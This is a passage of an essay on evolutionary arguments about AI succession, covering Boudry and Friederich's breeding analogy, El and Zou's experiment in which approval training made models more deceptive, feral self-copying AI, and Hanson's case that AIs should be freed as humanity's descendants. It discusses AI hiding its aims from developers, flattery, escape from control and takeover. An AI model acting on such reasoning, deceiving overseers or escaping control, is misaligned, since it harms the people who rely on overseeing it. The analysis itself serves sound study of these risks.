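Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but they deny that competition between AI companies is blind. They say Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection loose enough to include dog breeding to show that it acts on AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only where there is no breeder.

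Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or prevent it from having puppies. This process satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions, and it has favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in the same position. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild. If those people try to weed out models that deceive or seek power, such models will leave fewer successors.

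A domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. In their view, how a domesticated system turns out depends entirely on what its breeders want.

What selection favours also depends on what the breeders measure. Researchers tried to breed heavier Japanese quail, but they selected only on each bird's effect on its own weight and got birds that held back their companions' growth. A company that picks AI agents by the profit each one brings in could make the same mistake if part of that profit comes at the expense of people whose losses the company does not count.

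Boudry and Friederich answer worries about markets with the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines have competed hard for decades, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to lower its standards. These cases show that competition can reward safety. But false claims in an advertisement, or a slow loss of human influence over what machines do, are easier to miss than a plane crash, which everyone notices and which kills the airline's own customers.

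Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from aircraft in two important ways. AI has many more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure. Engineers also understand its inner workings far less well. Boudry and Friederich compare them with crop breeders before modern genetics, who did not know how inheritance worked and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but still chose which plants to grow.

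Unlike a domesticated potato, a sufficiently capable AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is right, but the selfishness might arise in another way, such as by an accident of training, and developers who reward good behaviour would then keep the models that hide it best. Boudry and Friederich insist that this process would be Darwinian only if deceit built up over many generations without the developers ever managing to counter it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that.

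Their view creates a different problem for successionists than Hendrycks's does. If people breed AI, an AI that outcompetes humanity will do so because people chose, one model after another, to make it that way. Its victory would result from human decisions, including careless ones, so nobody could attribute it to natural selection.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that present AI has no drives of its own that could make it selfish. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, so natural selection has equipped it to find food, avoid danger and compete. A language model does nothing to keep itself going. If the power fails, it stops until data centre staff restart it. People select technologies for their usefulness, and training automates much of that selection by adjusting a model's parameters until people approve of its answers.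 Heylighen concludes that this makes AI submissive, to the point of slavishly pleasing its users. He worries about flattery, since some chatbots have encouraged users in delusions and even suicide.

Hendrycks had warned of the same flattery three years earlier but drew the opposite lesson, that appearing useful can spread in place of being useful. Both descriptions fit, because a flatterer is submissive but also succeeds by misleading the person it serves. Selecting for users' approval is therefore not the same as selecting for their interests.

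Heylighen's account fits chatbots, which do nothing between prompts, better than it fits the agents Hendrycks has in mind, which may hold bank accounts and hire staff. Heylighen also expects models to pick up decent values from human writing, because most authors condemn murder and theft. But Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, uses the same writing to explain why models sometimes produce deceitful text. A model trained on people's stories will continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories usually go. If both are right, models learn good and bad habits from people, and their behaviour depends largely on which habits later training rewards.

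### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou, at Stanford University, tested what happens when language models are rewarded for winning an audience's approval. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

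For each source text, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts on both versions and chose one. El and Zou used these choices to train the model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they discarded the losing version and trained the model to produce the winning one, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In *text feedback*, they did the same but also trained the model to predict the simulated people's thoughts.

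Each trained model then competed against its untrained original. If training had made no difference, it would have won half the time, so El and Zou report how far its win rate rose above 50 percent. They used the larger model GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content in the texts. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Harm | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Texts with the harm, before | After |
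| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
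| Social media | Disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The harm became more common in nine of the ten rows. Rejection fine-tuning produced the same pattern, with slightly smaller gains on average. Some of the falsehoods were minor. In a pitch for a watch case, the untrained model did not mention the material, but after text feedback the model described soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a model's post put the number at 80. The models wrote these falsehoods despite instructions to be truthful.

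The paper's headline figures make these changes look larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.7 percent of posts to 4.8 percent. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" is also a gain in win rate, with no actual purchases involved.

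El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, 20 for each kind of harm, and mostly agreed with them. GPT-4o was least reliable on unsafe encouragement, missing 4 of 10 cases. The check also included only ten harmless texts for each kind of harm, which is too few to rule out false alarms in one or two percent of texts, and several of the rates in the table are no higher than that.

In one case, a model became both more competitive and more accurate. Llama's social media posts became more popular with both training methods, while disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 percent with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.5 percent with text feedback. Llama had started far less accurate than Qwen on this task, but after text feedback both had disinformation rates near 5 percent. Perhaps the simulated readers liked a style that produces about that much false content in any model that uses it,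 but two models are too few to tell.

The results also depended on who was in the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Text feedback now produced larger average gains in all three tasks. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent.

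The contrast is clearest in Qwen's sales pitches. With the original audience, text feedback raised Qwen's win rate by only half a point, while misrepresentation rose by 40 percent. With the new audience, the win rate rose by almost 8 points and misrepresentation by 6 percent, well within the variation between repeated checks. Misrepresentation therefore rose less where the win rate rose more, the opposite of what we would expect if winning depended on dishonesty. The experiment better fits the looser claim that training for approval often makes a model less honest, by an amount that depends on the task, the model and the audience's preferences.

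El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training with text feedback and say which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. Chance would very rarely produce a result so far from half, which confirms that training made the pitches more attractive to humans too. It does not establish that dishonesty was the reason. GPT-4o had found misrepresentation in fewer than 3 percent of the trained model's pitches, so most of their appeal must have come from something else.

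This experiment resembles breeding more than wild selection. El and Zou set the goal, each model was trained only once, and no agents copied themselves. The experiment therefore supports a position between Hendrycks and his critics, that people who select for approval may get some dishonesty they did not ask for, even while they fully control the models' reproduction. A developer can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, though the two researchers found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

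The experiment provides much less evidence about selection between companies. No customer in it receives the watch case, discovers that it is not silicone and returns it. Nobody leaves a bad review or sues under the American law against deceptive selling, and no company goes bankrupt. Boudry and Friederich rely on these pressures when they argue that markets can reward safe products, so a simulation that omits them cannot refute their argument. El and Zou themselves think that real users, who know things the pitch does not mention, might punish made-up claims and so reduce the problem. The simulation would be more realistic for a market where AI assistants do people's shopping, because sellers there would have to appeal to a model.

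The sellers in the experiment also never faced the same customer twice. El and Zou mention earlier simulations in which language models that met repeatedly developed cooperation and social norms. Repetition changes the incentives, because an agent that cheats its partner may later find nobody willing to deal with it. Whether competition between AI agents rewards honesty may therefore depend as much on how the market works as on how the agents work.

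### From breeding to wild selection

Domestic animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. For AI to go feral, a system would have to copy itself without permission, and the copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on. They would also have to compete for something scarce, such as computing time or money. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread as identical copies, but hackers have written some that alter their own code to escape antivirus software.

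Tierra, an older experiment, gives an idea of what might follow. It is a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, with no person choosing among them. Parasites evolved there, then parasites of those parasites, along with deception and arms races. *Evolvable AI* (2026) calls this an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises without human control, and contrasts it with a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction. The paper is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*.

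Tierra shows that software can evolve to exploit other software without anyone breeding it. It cannot show how a contest between AI and humanity would end, because its programs are tiny, all of one kind, and run under rules a programmer wrote. Moloch's Bargain has the same limitation, because its models competed for votes and clicks rather than for land, energy or food that another species needed.

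Müller and colleagues believe that some current research is moving AI closer to an ecosystem. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry's reply to them, discusses their most striking example, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of that agent, and tests whether the new version works and can do something interesting. Over the generations, the agents improve at programming, including at programming their own successors. Boudry points out that people chose the two collections of coding problems used as tests, so people still determine which agents have descendants. He is right, but people in this system control only which variants survive and no longer supply the variation.

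AI systems might one day take over that choice as well. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would then plan their successors deliberately, so selection would still not be blind. It would not be domestication as Boudry and Friederich define it either, because people would no longer control reproduction. Which traits spread would depend on the goals of the AI systems doing the selecting, so comparisons with dogs or lions would be of little help in predicting them.

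Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, even while humans remain the breeders. Farmers select for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect who controls whom. Developers select AI for intelligence, and greater intelligence allows humans to control other species. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But in the earlier paper, he and Friederich explain that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have such a conception. The chess example shows that skill alone does not make a program harder to control, but it is weak evidence about systems that understand their own situation.

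Another dispute concerns open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select the same models for holding people's attention or getting past filters, and hostile users may select them for their ability to attack. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central plan either, and that breeders with different aims tend to produce different breeds rather than one selfish type. If people with bad intentions breed a harmful AI, he blames those people and not evolution. This is a fair point about what to call the process, but blaming the breeders does not make the harmful AI less likely to spread.

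According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the three researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Without it, Szathmáry warns, evolvable AI may replace humans or at least dominate them in a new major transition. Centralised control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

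Boudry also wants to keep AI from going feral, but he expects that some eventually will, through accident or malice. Müller and colleagues add that attempts to destroy feral AI could make it tougher, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, because the copies best able to evade each attempt survive. Boudry foresees a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that decades of computer viruses have never caused a true catastrophe.

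He admits one important exception. Early humans, a uniquely intelligent species, drove several much less intelligent species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would meet stronger opposition, because domesticated AI would be on humanity's side. People would then depend on AI systems to fight other, perhaps very similar, AI systems, and would need a better way to decide which ones to trust than whether an audience liked what they wrote.

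## The argument that AIs are our descendants

Boudry expects people to side with tame AI systems against feral ones. Robin Hanson thinks people should side with their AI successors in general, for the same reason parents side with their children. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. He argues that AIs are our offspring, and that evolution gives nobody a reason to fight their offspring for being strange.

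He made this case in August 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and defended its central term in 2026 in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Together the two essays give the following argument:

1. Natural selection gives living things two habits. They are wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and they indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A descendant is any later thing that inherits traits from an earlier one. Traits can pass through culture as well as DNA, and in humans culture is now the more important route.
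3. AIs are inheriting human culture, and they will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
4. Future human-level AIs are therefore our descendants, and they are not our rivals, because they do not exist alongside us.
5. Hostility to them because they are strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson concludes that we should free AIs to adapt and to choose what they become. That conclusion depends on the further premise that people have a reason to avoid evolutionary mistakes, but neither essay defends this premise.

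The second premise is the most novel part of the argument. Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he holds that in humans they are now mostly culture. Developers want AIs to share our world, so they give AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, markets, law and liberty.

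Hanson says he means "descendant" literally. By his definition, if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are your descendants, though poor ones, because they share almost nothing with you and friction soon stops them. A computer virus has better prospects, especially if it can alter its own copies, and a novel may inspire more novels and more novelists. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these criteria.

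### The comparison with space

Hanson imagines someone who wants to stop people from ever leaving Earth. This person reasons that space is much bigger than Earth, so space people would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone here. Hanson grants that once both groups exist, each might sensibly favour its own side. But before anyone has left, there are no space people to oppose, and our descendants might end up in either place. He thinks AIs are also our descendants, except that they will spread through the range of possible minds instead of through physical space.

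Suppose humanity consists of two families, the Millers and the Smiths, with 100 members each on Earth, and space has room for 10,000 more people. If both families do equally well there, each grows to 5,100 members and still makes up half of humanity. A gene that made people oppose space travel would not have raised the Millers' share, and it would have left them with 5,000 fewer members.

Hanson calls groups like "Earth people" *infertile factions*, because favouring them does nothing to spread anyone's genes or ideas. He says the same of favouring one's own generation over later ones, but not of favouring one's family or region, which does spread one's traits. He introduced the term in a debate with Zvi Mowshowitz. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases several debates, including this one.

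The *Quillette* essay makes an exception for people who expect their descendants to be badly suited to space. If the Smiths took nine-tenths of the room in space, the Millers would grow from 100 members to 1,100, but their share of humanity would fall from half to about 11 percent.

The exception matters for AI because software carries no human DNA, whichever family built it. If people survive alongside AIs, every family can at least keep its place on Earth, as the Millers did. If AIs replace people, every family's DNA is lost, and a lineage that prevented this would outlast one that did not. So in terms of DNA, humanity is not an infertile faction. To defend replacement, Hanson has to show that cultural inheritance makes up for the loss of genetic inheritance.

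### Whether a cultural heir counts as a child

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson muddles different kinds of inheritance. A human body carries several lineages at once: DNA, memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another), and gut bacteria, which the body excretes and which would count as descendants under Hanson's scheme. What helps one lineage may harm another. For example, a monk with a hundred pupils passes on many ideas but no DNA. AIs are likely to inherit only our memes, so the post treats human resistance as one lineage's response to competition from another, not as an evolutionary mistake.

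Hanson answers that storing traits in DNA was always going to be temporary. That may be true, but the argument has to appeal to people's concern for their children, and it is not obvious that this concern depends on inheritance of any kind. Parents love adopted children who carry none of their DNA, which supports Hanson. But many love an adopted baby before it has learned any of their language, so cultural inheritance cannot explain the love either. A reader of the 2026 essay commented that people rarely value descendants as such. They love particular people they know, and they care about humanity because other humans experience life much as they do.

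In Hanson's sense, a novelist's daughter and her manuscript are both her descendants, but if her house is burning, she will save her daughter first. Hanson could reply that a manuscript inherits little and depends on people to copy it, and that advanced AIs would be much more like the daughter. Whether they would be depends on how much they inherit from humans.

The AI researcher Katja Grace pressed Hanson on this in another of the debates. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because people made it care, and Grace replies that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson expects later AIs to really care. He points out that adults also press children to act as if they shared adult values, until eventually they do. When he told Mowshowitz that AIs could inherit our choice of democracy over autocracy, Mowshowitz said nobody knows how to make that happen.

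Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who examined Hanson's views in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, also thinks this part needs more argument. Companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy, but that does not mean the AIs will have values like ours. Many employees fit into a firm without caring about its purpose. The flattering chatbots that worry Heylighen fit in well because users like them, yet they encourage some users' delusions.

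### Heirs that are also rivals

Hanson contrasts rivals with descendants, but the same being can be both. He classes human-level AIs only as descendants because they do not exist yet. That reason will no longer apply once they exist, and many of the people who built them would still be alive. By his own account of Earth and space, it might then make sense for humans and AIs each to look after themselves. That would be too late for the weaker side, which can refuse to create a stronger rival only before that rival exists.

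Hanson himself had described such a conflict in the spring of 2023. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* predicts that cultures will soon change so fast that people will share the world with descendants who have different values and more power. "We'd be in conflict," he writes. He meant human descendants, but if conflict can arise with them, descent does not prevent rivalry.

His own test of which descendants deserve indulgence also counts against AIs that would push humans out. One criterion is that they do little harm to other descendants, who include today's children. A farmer may gladly leave her farm to the cleverest of her three children, but probably not if she expects that child to evict the other two.

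Hanson doesn't expect AIs to force humans out. He argues that AIs will face legal and social incentives much as humans do, and that their makers monitor and test them closely. Carlsmith replies that Hanson assumes too much, since the incentives that protect people from murder or violent overthrow may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay supported Hanson by arguing that AIs need not unite against humans, just as clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't see themselves as a group and have no common cause. Such divisions make a coordinated attack less likely, but they would protect people less if many separate AIs, each pursuing its own business, left them with nothing to live on. Another reader doubted that divisions among AIs would help much unless many of them were reliably on our side.

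### Value drift, with and without AI

Many people fear AIs because their values may become alien to ours. Hanson answers that future humans' values will become alien too. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* derives this *value drift*, or change in what a civilisation cares about over generations, from three assumptions. It assumes that humans can absorb almost any culture, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. (An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double in under four months.) If all three hold, our descendants will soon be "unaligned" with us whether or not anyone builds AI.

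The third assumption is a bold forecast, and it is hard to see what besides AI would drive such growth. Still, much of Hanson's point would hold if growth were slower, because the drift would only take longer. He therefore asks why people dread strange AIs so much more than strange great-grandchildren. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which ignorance makes worse.

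As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worth almost nothing. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith answers that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and his neighbours don't, they may reasonably try to keep him from power. Carlsmith adds that the best-known pessimists aren't prejudiced against AIs for being made of silicon, since they are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

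Carlsmith accepts Hanson's claims about value drift for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants cared only about making paperclips and built a world we would find worthless even after full reflection. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson has extended the problem of AI values to humans, which doesn't make either problem less serious.

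Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to keep later generations Greek in outlook. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad we had not interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would change his mind if someone explained why it is wrong. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this is reassuring only if reason guided the change, and Hanson denies that it played much part. His position therefore implies that the Greeks would be horrified by us and that we should still copy their lack of control, which would likely lead to a future that horrifies us.

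Carlsmith does not think this settles how much control is right. He argues that steering the future does not have to mean fixing today's opinions for ever, and that choosing which people come to exist does not brainwash anyone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips, and you divert it to one that will create Bill, who loves duty, you have not altered Sally's mind. Carlsmith is still uneasy about such power over later generations. In his next essay, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points to a real discomfort.

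Mowshowitz also disputes the facts. He thinks that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian who visited our world would approve of much of it once the shock wore off. Hanson lists changes that might still offend such a visitor: people neglect the old gods, talk back to authority, disrespect their elders and put romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz replies that many old customs had practical purposes, and that the visitor would drop them on learning that they were no longer useful. Mowshowitz himself would be mostly fine with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he doesn't share those values. He believes that something about biological humans has kept their cultures within a range he can accept, and he doesn't expect AIs to stay within it. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that he would be "very confused and upset" if his grandchildren came to differ from him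 as much as he expects AIs to.

A plainer difference between drift and replacement is who survives. When values drift, parents grow old and their children live on, perhaps in ways the parents would deplore, but if AIs exterminate humanity, parents and children all die. An ancient Greek who foresaw our religion and marriages might have despaired, but he could still have expected to have living descendants. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* complained that Hanson compares the two scenarios without highlighting this difference. Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes lost jobs from worlds without biological creatures, and Carlsmith separates the problem of getting a good future from that of not getting everyone killed.

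The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson emphasizes the speed of change. In his debate with Hanson, he suggested that people can accept a change of one percent per generation, even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange, while a sudden takeover resembles an alien invasion. People who live through gradual change also have more chances to influence what replaces them.

Hanson replies to both points in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Cultural change without AI should also be fast, he writes, and he is not sure why clock time should matter as such. If drift runs a hundred times faster than today, a decade brings a thousand years' worth of change, and he doubts that human successors would then be sure to spare the people they displaced. His doubt is fair, since stronger peoples have often treated weaker ones badly. But that is a reason to fear human successors as well, not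 to fear AI less. Hanson also concedes that a single AI that improved itself very rapidly and took over would be less likely to respect the property of "obsolete humans" than a whole world of changed descendants would, though he finds that scenario implausible.

### Cultural drift and a more adaptive successor

Hanson's second argument is about the state of humanity without AI. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see far enough ahead and steer quickly enough for its speed. Hanson argues that for most of history, selection steered cultures. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them reluctant to change and largely independent of one another. War, famine and disease were common, and cultures that adopted harmful customs were soon replaced by their neighbours.

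Since then, Hanson says, cultural variety has collapsed into one worldwide elite culture, and peace and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and activists have changed customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. He calls the result *cultural drift*, in which customs change quickly and selection hardly corrects them. Firms and technologies still compete hard, so they keep improving. He worries instead about norms that an individual can't easily change alone, such as how many children to have, and he sees falling birth rates as the most plausible sign of trouble.

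The poultry research gives this some support, because Hanson's peasant world is closer than ours to the conditions in which selection among groups works. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains, he thinks selection between cultures adapts people better than selection within one, so he worries about cultures merging even while innovation continues.

If the trends continue, he expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Insular, fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would then inherit the world. He estimates that these groups double every 20 years. At that rate, a group of one million would number about a billion after two centuries, assuming that their children stay in the group and keep having large families. He thinks the current world order is likely to collapse and give way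 to a more adaptive successor, according to the notes to *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, his interview in Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series for The Trajectory.

The successor in this forecast is human, but Hanson extends the argument to AI in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. Most people oppose letting capitalism run more of human life, he argues, but they seem to accept that it runs much of the world of AIs, so competition among AIs for profit could restore strong selection on culture. He thinks people who love AIs could prevent this by protecting them from the market, and people who fear AIs could prevent it by forcing them to follow human culture. Forcing AIs to follow human culture is close to what most safety researchers want, so Hanson wants AI culture to escape the constraint they hope to impose. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he writes that his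 own culture brings tears to his eyes and that he now sees it as broken, so he is not motivated by contempt for it.

The biological objection is that "drift" may be the wrong word, because biologists use it for change without selection. *The demographic transition revisited*, a post on the same blog as *Are AIs really our descendants?*, argues that ideas which lower birth rates are not drifting, because they spread by using resources that people would otherwise have spent on having children. Ideas once passed mainly from parents to children, so an idea that prevented births also cut off its supply of new carriers. Now that people learn mostly from strangers, an idea can spread while its carriers have fewer children, as a parasite can. On this account, modern culture is very well adapted to spreading itself, but not to the survival of the people who carry it.

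The word "adaptive" raises the same difficulty for AI. An AI culture may be adaptive because it earns profits, because it gets copied, or because it helps humans to thrive. A reader of Hanson's proposal pointed out that the obvious way for AIs to become more adaptive in the first two senses would be to exclude people. In that case, a proposal meant to remedy a decline marked by falling population would preserve the civilisation by removing its people.

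Greater intelligence also does not guarantee that a successor would last. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* imagines ants with the intelligence of pigeons but without the instincts to dig nests, leave scent trails, sting predators or tend their brood. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving neither kind. Someone who wants AIs to take over because they are more adaptive therefore needs evidence that AIs can sustain themselves, though the example does not show that they would fail to.

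Hanson also proposes remedies that don't require AIs to replace humans. In *The End of Culture*, he suggests that people learn to steer culture deliberately, adopt more competent forms of government and come to value adaptation more. For example, governments might use markets to forecast how well small groups will do, and reward a group's leaders when its forecast improves. He doesn't call any of this easy, and he says that cultural drift might end soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy. But someone could accept everything he says about cultural decline and still prefer the human remedies, despite their difficulty.

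### Reasons to do what selection favours

Even if indulging AIs were the adaptive choice, it would not follow that anyone should do it. People often make maladaptive choices without regret, such as using contraception, adopting unrelated children and giving money to strangers. Few would stop on hearing that selection does not favour these choices.

Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages disappear, so whatever you want your lineage to achieve, you should want it to survive. This works as practical advice only if what survives still pursues what you wanted. If the founders of a choir want people to sing Bach, they have a reason to keep it solvent, but not by giving up music. Similarly, if people want their grandchildren to live well, a lineage that survives without grandchildren doesn't give them what they want.

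Hanson put the point more cautiously to Mowshowitz, arguing that favouring humans over AIs is not adaptive and that "maybe" we should therefore embrace it less on reflection. He added that a creature loyal to its lineage will win out over one loyal to its present form. Mowshowitz said that he did favour humans and thought this was good. He then asked how bad AIs would have to be before Hanson wished that nobody had built them. Hanson said he finds such judgements very hard, but he would regret AIs if he would rather humanity had lived a while longer and then gone extinct. He also admitted that a vast, uniform universe would disappoint him, because he hopes for something complex and interesting. A uniform population can be extremely good at spreading, so Hanson also wants something from the future besides descendants who outcompete their rivals.

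## Whether winning shows greater worth

A simpler case for succession than Hanson's treats victory itself as the mark of worth:

1. Competition produces better things.
2. AI systems would win a competition with humans.
3. So AI systems would be better than humans, and the world would be better under their control.

The case for succession changes the meaning of "better" partway through. In the first premise it means fitter, and even then the premise holds for whole populations only under narrow conditions. In the conclusion it means morally better. The same shift occurs with "light" in an old example used by logic teachers: feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. If "better" meant "fitter" throughout, the conclusion would only repeat that AI would win. Using the moral sense throughout would require evidence for the first premise that competition favours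 the good, which facts about fitness alone cannot supply.

David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complaining that writers on morals move without explanation from how things are to how they ought to be. The logical gap between the two kinds of claim is now called the *is-ought gap*. Facts still matter in ethics. If engineers find that a bridge is about to collapse, the council has an excellent reason to close it, but only because the council also thinks it should keep people from dying. The case for succession likewise needs a premise about what is worth having, and its defenders have proposed several.

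### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that conduct is better the more evolved it is. He thought highly evolved conduct does more to lengthen and enrich the lives of the person acting, their children and everyone else. He expected evolution to lead to a peaceful society of people who cooperate freely, and he did not admire brute force.

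The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin in public for more than thirty years, argued against taking moral guidance from evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He observed that "fittest" sounds like "best" and so takes on a moral connotation, but what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Spencer objected that moral feelings are themselves products of evolution. Huxley had already answered this in the lecture by pointing out that immoral feelings evolved too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Explaining how both kinds of feeling arose gives no reason to prefer either. He concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the struggle for existence.

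In an introduction he added a year later, Huxley compared civilisation to a garden. If the gardener leaves, wild plants crowd out the cultivated ones. This shows that the wild plants are better suited to untended soil. The gardener already knew that, and weeded because of it.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore identified the mistake more exactly in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He wrote that people take "survival of the fittest" to mean the survival of whatever best serves a good purpose, when it means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive. Moore suspected that Spencer had treated "more evolved" as meaning "better", and he called this kind of error the *naturalistic fallacy*. By his test, "evolved" and "good" differ in meaning because someone who understands both words can still wonder whether a highly evolved creature is good. Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can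 seriously wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried.

Philosophers still argue about how strongly our ability to ask whether what is fit is also good shows that fitness and goodness are different things. People once wondered whether water was H₂O, and the two turned out to be the same even though the words differ in meaning. Fitness and goodness might also be the same thing. But chemists had to show that water is H₂O, and a defender of competition would have to show that goodness is fitness.

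Moore also noticed that Spencer thought life good only if it brings more pleasure than pain, which would make pleasure his real standard. Moore saw no fallacy in claiming that more evolved things happen to be better, but he insisted that anyone relying on this claim first work out what makes things good, and then check whether more evolved things have more of it.

### When the winner is a virus

Suppose a virus that lives harmlessly in bats passes to humans, kills all of them and persists in the bats. It has outcompeted humans biologically, since it still reproduces and they do not. If competition produces morally better things, the world has improved. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the premise that competition produces better things is false if "better" means morally better.

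Huxley's and Moore's objections both apply. The virus won because it suited conditions such as crowded cities and air travel, and its victory shows only that it spread well in those conditions.

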